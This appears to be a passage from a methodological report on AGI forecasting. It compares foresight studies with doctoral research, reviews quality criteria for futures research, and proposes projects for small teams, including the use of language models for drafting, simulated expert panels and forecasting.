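A forecast is harder to check when people act on it. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. Sarma and colleagues describe how the industry turned this observation into a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast's long success is therefore partly evidence of how well it coordinated the industry.

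Forecasts of AGI could influence the outcomes they predict. An early date may attract money and staff, which speeds up development, while a late one may discourage investment or make governments complacent. A forecast can also defeat itself. If a ministry reads that entry-level jobs will fall by 30 per cent, pays firms to hire juniors, and sees a fall of only 10 per cent, the forecast looks wrong even though it may have led to the better result.

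Forecasters can partly deal with this by stating the policy they assume, such as "if the government introduces no new hiring subsidy". In August 2026, the AI Futures Project similarly decided that its dates would assume AI development as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the dates. Reviewers could then check only other parts of the model, such as the growth of computing power and the rate at which algorithms improve.

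## How foresight studies compare with doctoral research

It can take years to find out whether a foresight study was right. Examiners can judge doctoral research as soon as the candidate submits it, because they assess how the candidate reached the result. Doctoral research is therefore a useful comparison for anyone who has to judge a study of advanced AI long before its target year.

### What a doctorate requires

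The British national descriptor for doctorates, quoted in the UK Council for Graduate Education's guide *About Postgraduate Research*, requires candidates to create and interpret new knowledge through work good enough to satisfy peer review and merit publication. York St John University's *Learning Outcomes for the award of research degrees* also requires a systematic understanding of a substantial body of knowledge at the forefront of the candidate's field, and the ability to design and carry out a project that produces new knowledge. The *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from the Quality Assurance Agency for UK Higher Education adds that graduates should be able to choose suitable methods and justify them.

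At least two examiners usually assess the thesis, at least one of them from outside the university. They normally write separate reports before exchanging views, then question the candidate in a closed oral examination, partly to check that the candidate wrote the thesis. Few candidates fail outright, but examiners often ask for changes, commonly allowing three to six months for minor ones and up to a year for major ones. An examiner can therefore delay the degree until the candidate has dealt with a fault.

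The new knowledge that a doctorate requires may be modest. QAA accepts the original application of existing knowledge, so a candidate does not have to invent a method. The work can also be closely tied to practical decisions. In an engineering doctorate, an industrial partner sets the topic, and some professional doctorates lead directly to changes in policy.

### What a foresight commission asks for

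A client who commissions a foresight study wants it to cover everything that could affect a decision and to arrive before the decision is due. The study does not have to produce new knowledge. A ministry may gain most from a team that combines what specialists in several fields already know, although that alone would not earn a doctorate.

| | Doctorate | Commissioned foresight study |
|---|---|---|
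| Question | A narrow gap in what researchers know | A decision that involves many fields |
| Evidence | A search of the literature and, usually, new data | Existing trends and documents, plus expert judgement |
| Method | The candidate defends it against alternatives | It has to fit the deadline and the client |
| Replication | Another researcher should be able to repeat the work | Hard to repeat where the result came from discussions |
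| Review | Examiners can recommend against the degree | Anything from formal peer review to comments from the sponsor |
| Time | Often three or four years full-time | Usually months |
| Team | One candidate with supervisors | Several authors, often with a panel of experts |
| Useful life | Long if the contribution is a method | Short for claims about the best AI models |

The difference in time matters most for AI. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would grow fourfold during an eight-month project like CFG's and 4,096-fold (2¹²) during a four-year doctorate. A doctoral candidate who wants the thesis to be useful on completion should therefore choose a question whose answer does not depend on what the best model can do, such as how experts revise their estimates when they see other people's reasons.

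### Building scenarios: a thesis and a policy study

*A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing* (Thompson, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Durban University of Technology, offers a method as its main contribution. The usual ways of building scenarios are slow, and they rely on small groups of senior people who may share the same biases. Thompson asks whether a combination of computer analysis and judgements from a wider group could do better. The method has six steps:

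1. Search the published literature for factors that affect the subject.
2. Enter the strength of each factor's influence on the others in a matrix, using statistical results from earlier studies.
3. Use an impact analysis technique called ADVIAN to find the factors that drive the system and are uncertain.
4. Recruit participants through the social network X and ask those who qualify as experts how the remaining factors affect one another.
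5. Combine their judgements in a second matrix.
6. Run a cross-impact balance analysis to find the combinations that hold together.

The second step is the most unusual because it uses statistical results where foresight teams normally ask a few experts to guess the numbers. These results are path coefficients, which estimate how strongly one factor predicts another, for example how strongly trust in a technology predicts the intention to use it.

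Thompson tested the software for the third step on two existing datasets, one from a 2010 paper by Linss and Fried and the other from 2018 research by Thompson and two colleagues on business software in universities. A test like this can catch coding mistakes, such as the one in CFG's rule on open-weight models, but a program that calculates correctly may still pick the wrong factors.

Thompson then applied the whole method to the adoption of renewable energy and to the adoption of AI in higher education. For each subject, the analysis produced a set of fully consistent scenarios and a second set with a different consistency threshold, so readers can see how much the result depends on the threshold. The two applications are good evidence that the method works in practice in more than one field, but weaker evidence that it saves time, reduces bias and brings in more diverse views. To test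 those claims, a researcher would have to give the same question to a conventional expert panel and compare the time taken and the results. People who answer a post on X also select themselves, so a larger group may still have a narrow outlook.

The method would be hard to use for advanced AI, because it admits only factors that earlier researchers have measured. Many researchers have surveyed people about adopting a new technology, but nobody has a path coefficient for the effect of automated AI research on the rivalry between the United States and China, since automated AI research at the relevant scale has not yet existed long enough to study. CFG included both factors because they could change major decisions, and requiring stricter evidence for each factor would have excluded the ones that matter most.

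CFG says that it does not present its report as "a universally replicable method or an academic framework", and that the approach may not suit other projects. It calls the report a transparent record of how the team combined structured tools with expert judgement under practical constraints. This description is fair, and the record is unusually full. It defines 22 of the 25 original factors and gives reasons for 13 of the 16 that the team dropped. The disclaimer accounts for the eight months of internal discussion that nobody can repeat, but it does not cover whether the rules in the code match their explanations, which any reader can check.

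CFG's expert reviewers helped shape the scenarios, so their role was closer to that of doctoral supervisors than examiners. Some experts could not attend the feedback sessions, and a few who had agreed to help could not take part fully. CFG mentions no reviewer who saw the study only once it was finished and had the power to stop its publication.

### Detecting weak signals: a thesis and a scan

*Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Strathclyde, is about horizon scanning. In the 1970s the management scholar Igor Ansoff argued that organisations could prepare for disruption by acting on its faint early signs, or "weak signals". Organisations often miss these signals because of "filters", the habits and beliefs that keep people from noticing a signal or taking it seriously. Venugopal asked whether machine learning helps people detect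 weak signals and how it affects these filters.

The thesis begins with a systematic literature review, followed by two case studies and a round of expert interviews. In the first case, SBS 2035, Venugopal surveyed, interviewed and observed participants. In the second, students recorded their ideas about six South American countries on shared online boards, which Venugopal analysed alongside interviews. The software was a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The model drew on academic papers, websites, news media and Twitter posts.

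The results were mostly negative. Machines did not seem to help experts detect weak signals. Experts already knew much of what the software found, though novices did seem to gain something from it. Using machines did not remove the filters and even seemed to strengthen them.

These findings are plausible, but they show only whether the output was new to the reader, not whether the signal was real or important. An expert may already know a signal that later proves decisive, and a novice may be impressed by one that leads nowhere. Topic models are also much simpler than the large language models many scanners now use. Venugopal recommends that foresight experts learn to write good instructions for large language models, but results from a topic model can't show how much that would help.

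The thesis is most useful when read alongside a practical scan. The European Commission's scan by Eulaerts and colleagues, for example, still counted large language models as a weak signal after the release of ChatGPT. An official new to the field might have learned something from that entry, but an AI specialist would not have. Unlike Venugopal, Eulaerts and colleagues produced a list that a department could use straight away. But someone who commissions a scan could learn from Venugopal to ask who will read it, and to have specialists mark the entries they already know before the team counts its discoveries.

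### RAND's review and the rules for systematic reviews

Sarma and colleagues say that their report on AGI forecasting is not a systematic review. In a systematic review, the researchers settle the question, the search terms and the rules for including a source before they start, so that others can repeat the search. Many systematic reviews follow PRISMA, a standard for reporting how many records a search found and why the researchers excluded some. Thompson used PRISMA to find factors for both applications.

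The RAND team instead started with the main approaches its members already knew and widened the search from there, because most of the literature on AGI forecasting is outside the indexes that systematic reviewers search. This was reasonable for a report meant to introduce decision-makers to the field, because a few models dominate the debate and any specialist would name them.

The use of sources that no journal indexes is a less convincing reason for not recording the search, because a team can still list the forums it searched, the words it used and the items it rejected. Sarma and colleagues say that a more systematic treatment would be a valuable contribution, and it would suit a doctoral candidate well.

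The researchers drafted the review with language models, which took dozens of rounds of correction. They caught references to papers that did not exist, wrong publication years and quotations attributed to the wrong people, so each coauthor finally checked every reference independently. They warn that nobody may be able to repeat the process exactly, because newer models have replaced the ones they used. Readers can still check the result, since the sources and arguments are public. This matters more than being able to repeat the drafting, because the review draws on no new data.

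A doctoral candidate could not work this way as easily, because the degree certifies a person's ability to do research and examiners need to know whose work they are reading. A ministry mainly needs to know whether a report is correct and who is responsible for it. Sarma and colleagues accept responsibility for any remaining errors.

### Whether research on the future can be scientific

Some people doubt that any foresight study, however careful, could meet scientific standards. Nobody can observe the year 2040 or run an experiment on it. Two competent teams can also apply the same method to the same subject and reach different scenarios, because their knowledge and values differ. Gerhold and Schuell (2018), in *Standards and Quality Criteria for Futures Research*, say that empirical social research has well-established quality criteria, while how to assess quality in scientific futures research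 remains an open question.

*Standards and quality criteria of futures research* (Gerhold, Holtmannspötter et al., 2015), written by researchers and practitioners in German-speaking countries, divides its standards into three groups. The first covers what is specific to studying the future. Researchers should treat any statement about the future as something they have constructed from present knowledge, and they should distinguish possible, probable and preferable futures. The second group contains the ordinary rules of good research, such as clear aims, transparency and suitable methods. The third concerns usefulness to the people the study is meant for.

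The first group includes a standard that answers the sceptics, called validation by argumentation. Other people can examine a scenario's assumptions and how it combines them, even though nobody can compare the scenario with the future. For example, a scenario of mass unemployment by 2032 relies on claims about what AI can do now, how firms have adopted earlier technologies and how quickly retraining has worked, all of which critics can test today.

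A well-argued forecast may still be badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra, for example, gave reasons for her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, and it was far too low. Her error is a serious objection to treating good arguments as proof, but a weaker objection to requiring them, because she had named this estimate as the input she trusted least. Readers who followed her reasoning knew where the forecast was most likely to fail.

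Shala (2015), in *Discussing the socio-epistemic underpinning of foresight quality criteria*, asks how anyone can know whether the quality criteria are themselves valid. Shala proposes to ground them in social epistemology, the study of how groups of people produce and justify knowledge, and takes as an example a set of six criteria for judging a whole collection of futures:

- It covers a wide range of futures that could matter to the client.
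- It includes the most important ones.
- It takes account of all kinds of facts about causes.
- It explains those facts with as few scenarios as possible.
- Many kinds of users can understand it.
- The main clients can understand it and benefit from it.

The criteria pull against each other. A team that adds futures to satisfy the first will do worse on the fourth. Under the rules for using the set, one study is better than another only if it is better on at least one criterion and at least as good on all the rest. Two studies will seldom meet that condition. Suppose that each criterion is equally likely to favour either study, independently of the others, and that there are no ties. The chance that the same study wins on all six is:

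2 × 0.5⁶ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

The criteria are therefore more useful for checking one study than for ranking several. A study can also meet the last two even if it is wrong, because a client may fully understand a scenario and act on it confidently although its assumptions are false.

Social epistemology bases a claim's credibility on a community's criticism, which works only if the community includes people who disagree. This is a clear weakness in AI forecasting, where the circle of reviewers is small. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave feedback on both CFG's scenarios and RAND's report, and Ajeya Cotra commented on the RAND report, which assesses her model. Both know the subject very well, and the RAND team also consulted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress. But approval from the usual reviewers is weaker evidence of a study's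 credibility than a long list of acknowledgements suggests.

A good theory might provide a firmer basis for the criteria. Piirainen and Gonzalez (2015), in *Theory of and within foresight*, note a long-standing complaint that foresight lacks a coherent theory, and add that people who call for one rarely say what it should cover. Their title suggests two kinds of theory. A theory of foresight would explain how the activity works, such as why anonymous feedback changes experts' minds, while a theory within foresight would explain its subject, such as why some firms adopt AI faster than others.

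Thompson responds to the same complaint with four theories. General systems theory and complexity theory are about how the parts of a system interact. Constructivism holds that people create scenarios together rather than discover them. Potential surprise theory recommends considering how plausible an event is, and paying particular attention to unlikely events that would have large effects. With four theories to choose from, a researcher can justify almost any decision about method afterwards. A theory is more useful when it predicts something that could turn out false. For example, potential surprise theory suggests that experts who rate how much an event would surprise them will think of more disruptive futures than experts who give probabilities. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning the members of a panel to one method or the other.

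Foresight can be studied scientifically because its methods exist and produce results now, although sceptics are right that no amount of rigour can confirm a scenario in advance. The trial of the IDEA protocol on the Great Barrier Reef was an ordinary experiment, with random groups and measured outcomes. Doctoral researchers can also study foresight as a human activity. *Knowledge creation in foresight* (Dufva, 2015), a dissertation at Aalto University in Finland, examines how foresight practice creates knowledge about futures, by which Dufva means the perceptions of the future that participants express.

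### What foresight teams should borrow

Recording its searches is the easiest doctoral practice for a foresight team to copy, since the team has to search anyway. A method chapter takes more time but is worth it when it lets a reader find an error, as CFG's did.

Outsiders who have a study's data and code can improve the study as well as correct it. ErnestScribbler and Fithian could reanalyse METR's time horizons because they had the results. Some clients will refuse to publish, and AI companies withhold evidence for commercial or security reasons, but the team can at least release its own calculations and mark the inputs that outsiders cannot check.

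Nearly every report states its limits, but many of these statements are too vague to be useful. CFG concedes that its expert group may have under-represented "certain perspectives", but doesn't specify which ones or what difference they would have made. It is much more helpful about DeepSeek's release, which it says came too late for structured feedback. Readers therefore know to check the scenarios' claims about Chinese models more carefully.

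Doctoral-style outside examination suits foresight studies well if the team keeps its two most valuable features. The examiner should have had no part in the work, and should write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. The doctoral timetable, however, is too slow. Dufva submitted the dissertation on 5 October 2015 and defended it 109 days later, on 22 January 2016. Sarma and colleagues drafted their whole report in less time than that, and during 25 days of their drafting four leading companies released major new models. A foresight team therefore needs an examiner who can read the report in a week or two.

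Two other academic customs would harm foresight studies. The first is justifying a study by a narrow gap in the literature. Researchers may have ignored a question because the answer would not matter, and a ministry planning for job losses needs an answer that combines AI, economics and law, even if each has already been well covered. The second is the multi-year cycle. Thompson published the first article from the doctoral research in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and submitted the thesis in March 2026. That pace is acceptable for research on a method such as cross-impact balance analysis, which has been in use since 2006, but too slow for a study of what AI systems can do.

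Doctoral candidates are better placed to test whether a method works. Commissioned teams rarely do so, because the client pays for an answer about AI and cares little whether a second method would have given a different one. Using both methods would also cost nearly twice as much. A firm that sells scanning software has no reason to publish evidence that experts learn little from it. Venugopal's mostly negative result of that kind counted as a contribution to knowledge and helped earn the degree.

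## What a small team can do to improve the methods

People can sometimes do useful work on methods without a university or a paying client. The pseudonymous writer titotal, working alone, found places where the code of an influential AI forecast did not match its description. One to three people can do several similar projects with public data, and two published research agendas are a good place to look for them.

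### Two research agendas

Sarma and colleagues wrote theirs as a request for proposals. It has five priorities:

- adversarial validation, in which independent critics try to break influential forecasting models
- forecasts of intermediate milestones that resolve within 6 to 24 months
- better measurement of what AI systems can do
- models of how AI spreads through the economy
- monitoring that would give early warning of rapid gains

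They concede that these can't all matter. If AGI arrives within a few years, most of the work will become irrelevant. They keep the full list because building something unnecessary would do far less harm than lacking something essential.

An older research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), came out of a Delphi study. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered four open questions, such as which topics people neglect. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest and sent a summary back for comment. Twelve of the experts then scored the research questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

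The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as most important, with a mean of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, with 4.54. Many experts left items blank, so each mean comes from only eight people. If one of them had rated validation a point lower, its mean would have fallen by 0.125 and the order would have changed.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call validation the most feasible question, but in their own results it scored 3.84 for feasibility, well below the 4.31 for how to aggregate and report metrics. The panel was also narrow, since most of its 15 members belonged to the community around the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, according to the announcement of *Forecasting AI Progress* posted there. The scores therefore reflect what one small group wanted in 2020. Still, six years later RAND's team listed much the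 same need first, which suggests that few people had done the work in between.

### Which items need an institution

Some priorities require access to unreleased models or company data, money to pay hundreds of people, or staff who will still be there in five years. Nearly every priority also includes a smaller job that uses what a large organisation has already published.

| RAND priority | Needs an institution | Possible for one to three people |
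|---|---|---|
| Adversarial validation | Permanent review bodies, independent of AI companies | Rebuild one model; compare the assumptions of several |
| Intermediate milestones | Tournaments with prizes and years of tracking | Score published forecasts; test question wordings |
| Capability measurement | Secure tests of unreleased models | Reanalyse published results |
| Economic diffusion | Data from many firms; controlled trials of productivity | Follow the adoption of AI in one occupation |
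| Monitoring | AI companies' internal figures | Design a reporting format; update a sheet of public indicators every quarter |

The economic row is the hardest for a small team, since AI companies hold much of the best data on how firms use their products. But a single economist could add a lot. Sarma and colleagues complain that computer scientists dominate AI forecasting and are ill-equipped to predict how a technology spreads.

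Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise newcomers to begin with a literature review, because they learn the background by writing one. They also warn people with no experience of expert elicitation against practising on AI experts, who are few and may refuse the next survey after a bad one. Doctoral students in AI are a better group to start with.

### Six projects

Each of the projects below should take one to three people a few weeks to a few months. The tests of success are suggestions, and a team should choose its own before it starts.

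| Project | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a public model | Working code and a list of differences from the original | An outsider runs the code and gets the published dates |
| Compile a register of assumptions | A table with a row for each assumption and a column for each model | Swapping the values that differ explains most of the gap between the models' dates |
| Score old forecasts | A public file of forecasts, outcomes and scores | Two people who judge the outcomes separately agree on at least 90 per cent |
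| Standardise question wordings | About 20 questions with resolution criteria | Test readers reach the same verdict on invented borderline cases |
| Write a reporting template | One page of fields | Two strangers fill it in from the same study and give the same answers |
| Revise a scenario set | One new or rewritten scenario | At least one real policy gets a different rating in a stress test |

A first replication should be of a small model. One candidate is Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" framework of 2021, which needs no estimate of the brain's computation. It treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts to build AGI and applies variants of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen when it has never happened before. In a simple version, *f* is the chance that the very first attempt would have succeeded, *n* is the number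 of failures so far and *N* is the number of attempts still to come:

chance of success within *N* attempts = *N* / (*n* + *N* + 1/*f* − 1)

Suppose each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as one attempt. That gives 70 failures, with 14 attempts left until 2040. Alternatively, research might grow so fast that the next 14 years contain as many attempts as the last 70. With illustrative values for *f*, the chance of AGI by 2040 would be:

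| First-attempt chance | One attempt a year | 70 more attempts by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 16% |

A replicator who has built this table knows which parts of the full model to check. Sarma and colleagues report that the model's central estimates range from the 2030s to mid-century, depending especially on what counts as an attempt and how fast research inputs grow. The replicator should check that the code counts attempts as described. If it does, the arithmetic is sound, but past failures may still be a poor guide to AGI.

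A register of assumptions helps when two similar models disagree. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" works much like Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, but it uses scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's performance improves with computation and data, to derive an upper limit on the computation required. Cotra's 2022 update gave a median of about 2040, and Epoch AI's model gave about 2033 in March 2026. To find out why, a team could put Epoch AI's computation requirement into Cotra's model and keep everything else the same. If the date hardly changes, the gap must come mostly from other inputs, such as spending or the price of chips.

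A team that scores old forecasts should choose which ones to score before looking up any results. Otherwise it will tend to pick forecasts it remembers as very good or very bad. It also helps to include several kinds of forecaster. In the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters at Hypermind still expected too little progress. Someone who scored only one of these groups would have drawn the wrong conclusion about forecasters in general.

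Question wordings need testing on people, and small samples limit what a test can show. Suppose 100 doctoral students answer a question about the chance of some AI result, half of them in each wording, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is:

25 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 5 points

Only a difference of about 10 points or more would stand out from chance, so the team could detect a badly misleading wording but not a subtly misleading one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a related project, a Delphi study in which doctoral students answer questions already on Metaculus. Researchers could then compare the two methods once the questions resolve.

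A one-page reporting template could have fields for the question and its resolution criteria, the cut-off date, the search terms, the number of experts invited and the number who answered. It should also include who funded the study, what the uncertainty range covers, who disagreed, which tasks the authors gave to language models, and when someone will check the forecasts. Most of this takes a few minutes to fill in if the team has kept records. The template becomes much more useful if several teams adopt it, so its designers should first try it on other people's published studies and remove any field that nobody can fill in.

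Revising an existing scenario set takes less work than writing a new one and keeps the results comparable. For instance, the British set of 2026 lacks a future with high capability and low adoption. A team could write one using the office's six scales and test two or three policies against it.

### Language models as extra staff

In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries and found that two thirds used AI in some part of their work. When asked about its benefits, 39 per cent named time savings, while only 7 per cent named better quality or scope. Their biggest worry was whether they could trust the output. Others mentioned the dominance of English-language and Western sources, and the danger that analysts would lose skills they no longer practised.

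The survey in the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) gives a fair picture of what its respondents do, but it is weak evidence about the profession because they all came from three networks, run by the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation. The reported time savings are the respondents' own impressions. METR's trial with software developers showed how wrong such impressions can be, and some practitioners complained that they now spent more time validating than imagining.

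RAND's report on AGI forecasting is a well-documented attempt to draft with language models. The lead researcher wrote structured outlines, and models from several companies turned them into drafts from their training knowledge. The researchers then checked facts, added recent publications and pointed out problems. The models proposed revisions, the researchers judged them, and they repeated this until the text was good enough. People did more of the work towards the end, but the prose remained mostly machine-written.

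Invented references are the best-known error in model-written drafts, and a careful assistant can catch them by looking up each one. Sarma and colleagues also found errors that only someone who knew the subject would notice. Some drafts merged two distinct concepts or stated a claim more confidently than its source did. Others contained outdated information, repeated points from earlier sections or used terms inconsistently. A small team that lacks an expert in some field should therefore not let a model write about that field unsupervised.

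Sarma and colleagues believe the procedure let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous report in less time. They may be right about the time, but they give no record of hours and had no second team writing the same report by hand. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. But if all the models shared a blind spot, comparing their drafts would not have revealed it.

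An experiment with a comparison group gives a better idea of where AI helps. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the effects of two AI products, with or without AI assistance. Teams with assistance did better work on a chatbot companion, but the quality hardly improved for software that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, perhaps because that task needs deeper expertise. Participants used the AI less when coming up with ideas than when sorting them and choosing responses. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints in the early stage, and only when a team is stuck. A foresight team could likewise list factors itself before asking a model for missing ones.

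### Simulated experts

Language models can also stand in for the experts. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play every member of several panels on Germany's energy transition to 2050.

Five simulated specialists agreed on 15 factors with three states each. For a cross-impact balance analysis, they then scored the influences between these states from −3 to +3 and stated their confidence in each score. There are 15 × 14 ordered pairs of factors and nine combinations of states in each pair, so a full matrix has 1,890 scores. A human expert who needed a minute for each would take more than 31 hours, which explains the appeal of a simulation. The software drew random values around the scores, more widely where confidence was low, and ran the analysis 10,000 times to produce possible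 paths to 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders chose one path, and three further specialists turned it into numbers for energy models.

Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up why the panel gave a particular score. Few human panels leave such a record. Ross and Ross also tested whether scenarios remained consistent after random changes to the scores.

The simulated panel set much of its own test, including the size of the random changes, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A scenario that holds up under changes of this size may still fail if the panel got the direction of one important influence wrong. The panel's stated confidence also determined how widely the software varied each score, so an overconfident model would produce too narrow a range of futures, however many times the software ran. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and reports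 no comparison with human experts or real events.

We learn even less from the choice of path, because the stakeholders had instructions to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and they picked one that does. An earlier check was supposed to remove implausible paths, such as those with a late rush or with backsliding after an improvement, but on the chosen path policy tightens only in 2045 and public acceptance falls at the end. Ross and Ross may have meant the check to cover only the main outcome, but a human reviewer would have asked whether they did.

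The deeper problem with such panels is that all the simulated experts come from one model with one set of training data, so they are less diverse than they appear. The transcripts contain plenty of dissent because Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. But if the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 1.1 independent experts by the formula for correlated experts. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which should help somewhat, but models from different companies learn from many of the same texts.

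A team that wants to use simulated experts can take some precautions:

- Ask each one in a separate conversation, so that none of them sees the others' answers.
- Put a deliberate error into the briefing and count how many notice it.
- Have a real expert score a random sample of the matrix without seeing the model's answers.
- Count the whole panel as one source, whatever the number of voices.

The sample can be small. If an expert and the model agree on the direction of influence in 48 of 60 scores, the rate of agreement is 80 per cent, give or take about 10 points. The team can then examine the 12 disagreements, where a human panel would probably be most useful. The team can also use a simulated panel to rehearse a workshop cheaply and find confusing questions before real experts see them.

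### AI forecasters

Language models can give probabilities as well as scenarios, and researchers have compared their forecasts with people's. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) summarises the early studies. Single models came close to human forecasters but did not beat them, while the combined answers of several models sometimes matched people's accuracy. In one study, people forecast 23 per cent more accurately with a model's help, and their forecasts stayed as varied as before. Other studies had less encouraging results.

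These results are old for this field. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used its ForecastBench benchmark to compare models with superforecasters on questions about politics, finance and other subjects. In 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. As Sarma and colleagues point out, matching people on well-specified questions would not show that models can forecast something as vague and distant as AGI.

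A small team can run its own trial alongside a study. It asks its experts and two or three models the same 30 short-range questions, stores the answers and scores them once the outcomes are known. The questions must concern events that are still in the future when the models answer, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of past events. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, the standard error of the average difference over 30 independent questions is 0.2/√30, or about 0.04. The trial could therefore detect an average difference of roughly 0.07 or more. Until the results are in, it is sensible to show the experts the models' forecasts only after they have given their own first estimates, and to publish both sets of forecasts.

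### Two people for six months

The plan below is illustrative and does not come from a published study. It assumes two people work full-time for the research council that has to decide on doctoral places by June 2027.

| Task | Person-months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | Resolution criteria, and a draft recommendation for each possible answer |
| Evidence | 2 | A search log and about 40 graded records |
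| Elicitation | 2 | Two rounds of private estimates from about 12 experts |
| Scenarios | 2 | Four scenarios, adapted from a published set |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | A table of single changes and one simulation |
| Exercise | 1 | A half-day session with the council's staff |
| Outside review | 1 | Two written reviews and the team's replies |
| Writing | 1 | A report of about 30 pages with a completed template |
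| Later scoring and updating | 1 | Scores after one year and after two |

The first eight tasks take 11 person-months, or five and a half months for two people. If the two people start at the beginning of December 2026, they finish in mid-May 2027, shortly before the council decides. The last person-month stays in the budget for scoring, which one of them does for two weeks in 2028 and two more in 2029.

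The main question concerns research jobs in 2032, so the team can't score the experts' forecasts until then. During the elicitation, it should also ask them ten questions whose answers will be known within two years, such as whether the number of advertised junior research posts will fall in 2027. Ten questions are too few to rank the experts, but the results can show whether the group as a whole expected too much or too little change.

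The team should invite the experts and book the reviewers in the first week, because busy people may need two months' notice. One person can lead on evidence and calculations and the other on experts and scenarios, as long as each checks the other's work. Language models can help sort documents and write code, but the plan includes no time savings from them, because somebody has to check everything they produce.

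If the budget shrinks, the team should cut the exercise first, because the council already has two clear options. Next, it could write two scenarios instead of four, which saves about a month. It could then replace the second round of elicitation with phone calls to the experts whose answers differ most from the rest. These three cuts would reduce the total to about nine person-months.

Whatever else the team cuts, it should keep the month for setting the question, because a mistake there wastes all the other months. It should also keep the outside review, since two people who have worked together for months will probably have stopped noticing their shared assumptions. The search log takes very little effort to keep, and nobody can reconstruct it later. Scoring is the task most likely to be dropped, because by then the client has its report and the team has moved on. The contract should therefore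 name who will do the scoring and when the scores will appear.

### What stays out of reach

A large expert survey costs too much for a team of this size. Paying $50 each to as many people as answered AI Impacts' latest survey would cost $79,000, not including the work of writing the questions. A panel that answers regularly for years also needs permanent staff to replace members who leave. Independent tests of AI models are harder still. If three professionals each attempted 30 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 3,600 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person, just to measure how long people take. Testing a model before its release also requires secure computers and the developer's trust.

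Small teams can make good use of other people's surveys. If the council's team puts one question from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to its own 12 experts, word for word, it can see whether they are more optimistic or pessimistic about AI than the panel. It can then ask them something the panel did not cover, such as how many research jobs would disappear if the panel's median forecast came true. This way, the team can use the experts' knowledge of universities without relying on them to predict the pace of AI progress.

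The team should download capability test results for each task where the evaluator publishes them, because a headline figure may hide poor or strong results on the kind of task the client cares about. It should record the version of the test and the date of the last correction, and check both again just before the report goes out. A small team can also write to the people who run panels and tests to propose a question or a task. Adding one question to an existing survey takes its organisers little work, and the answers would come from many more experts than the team could recruit.
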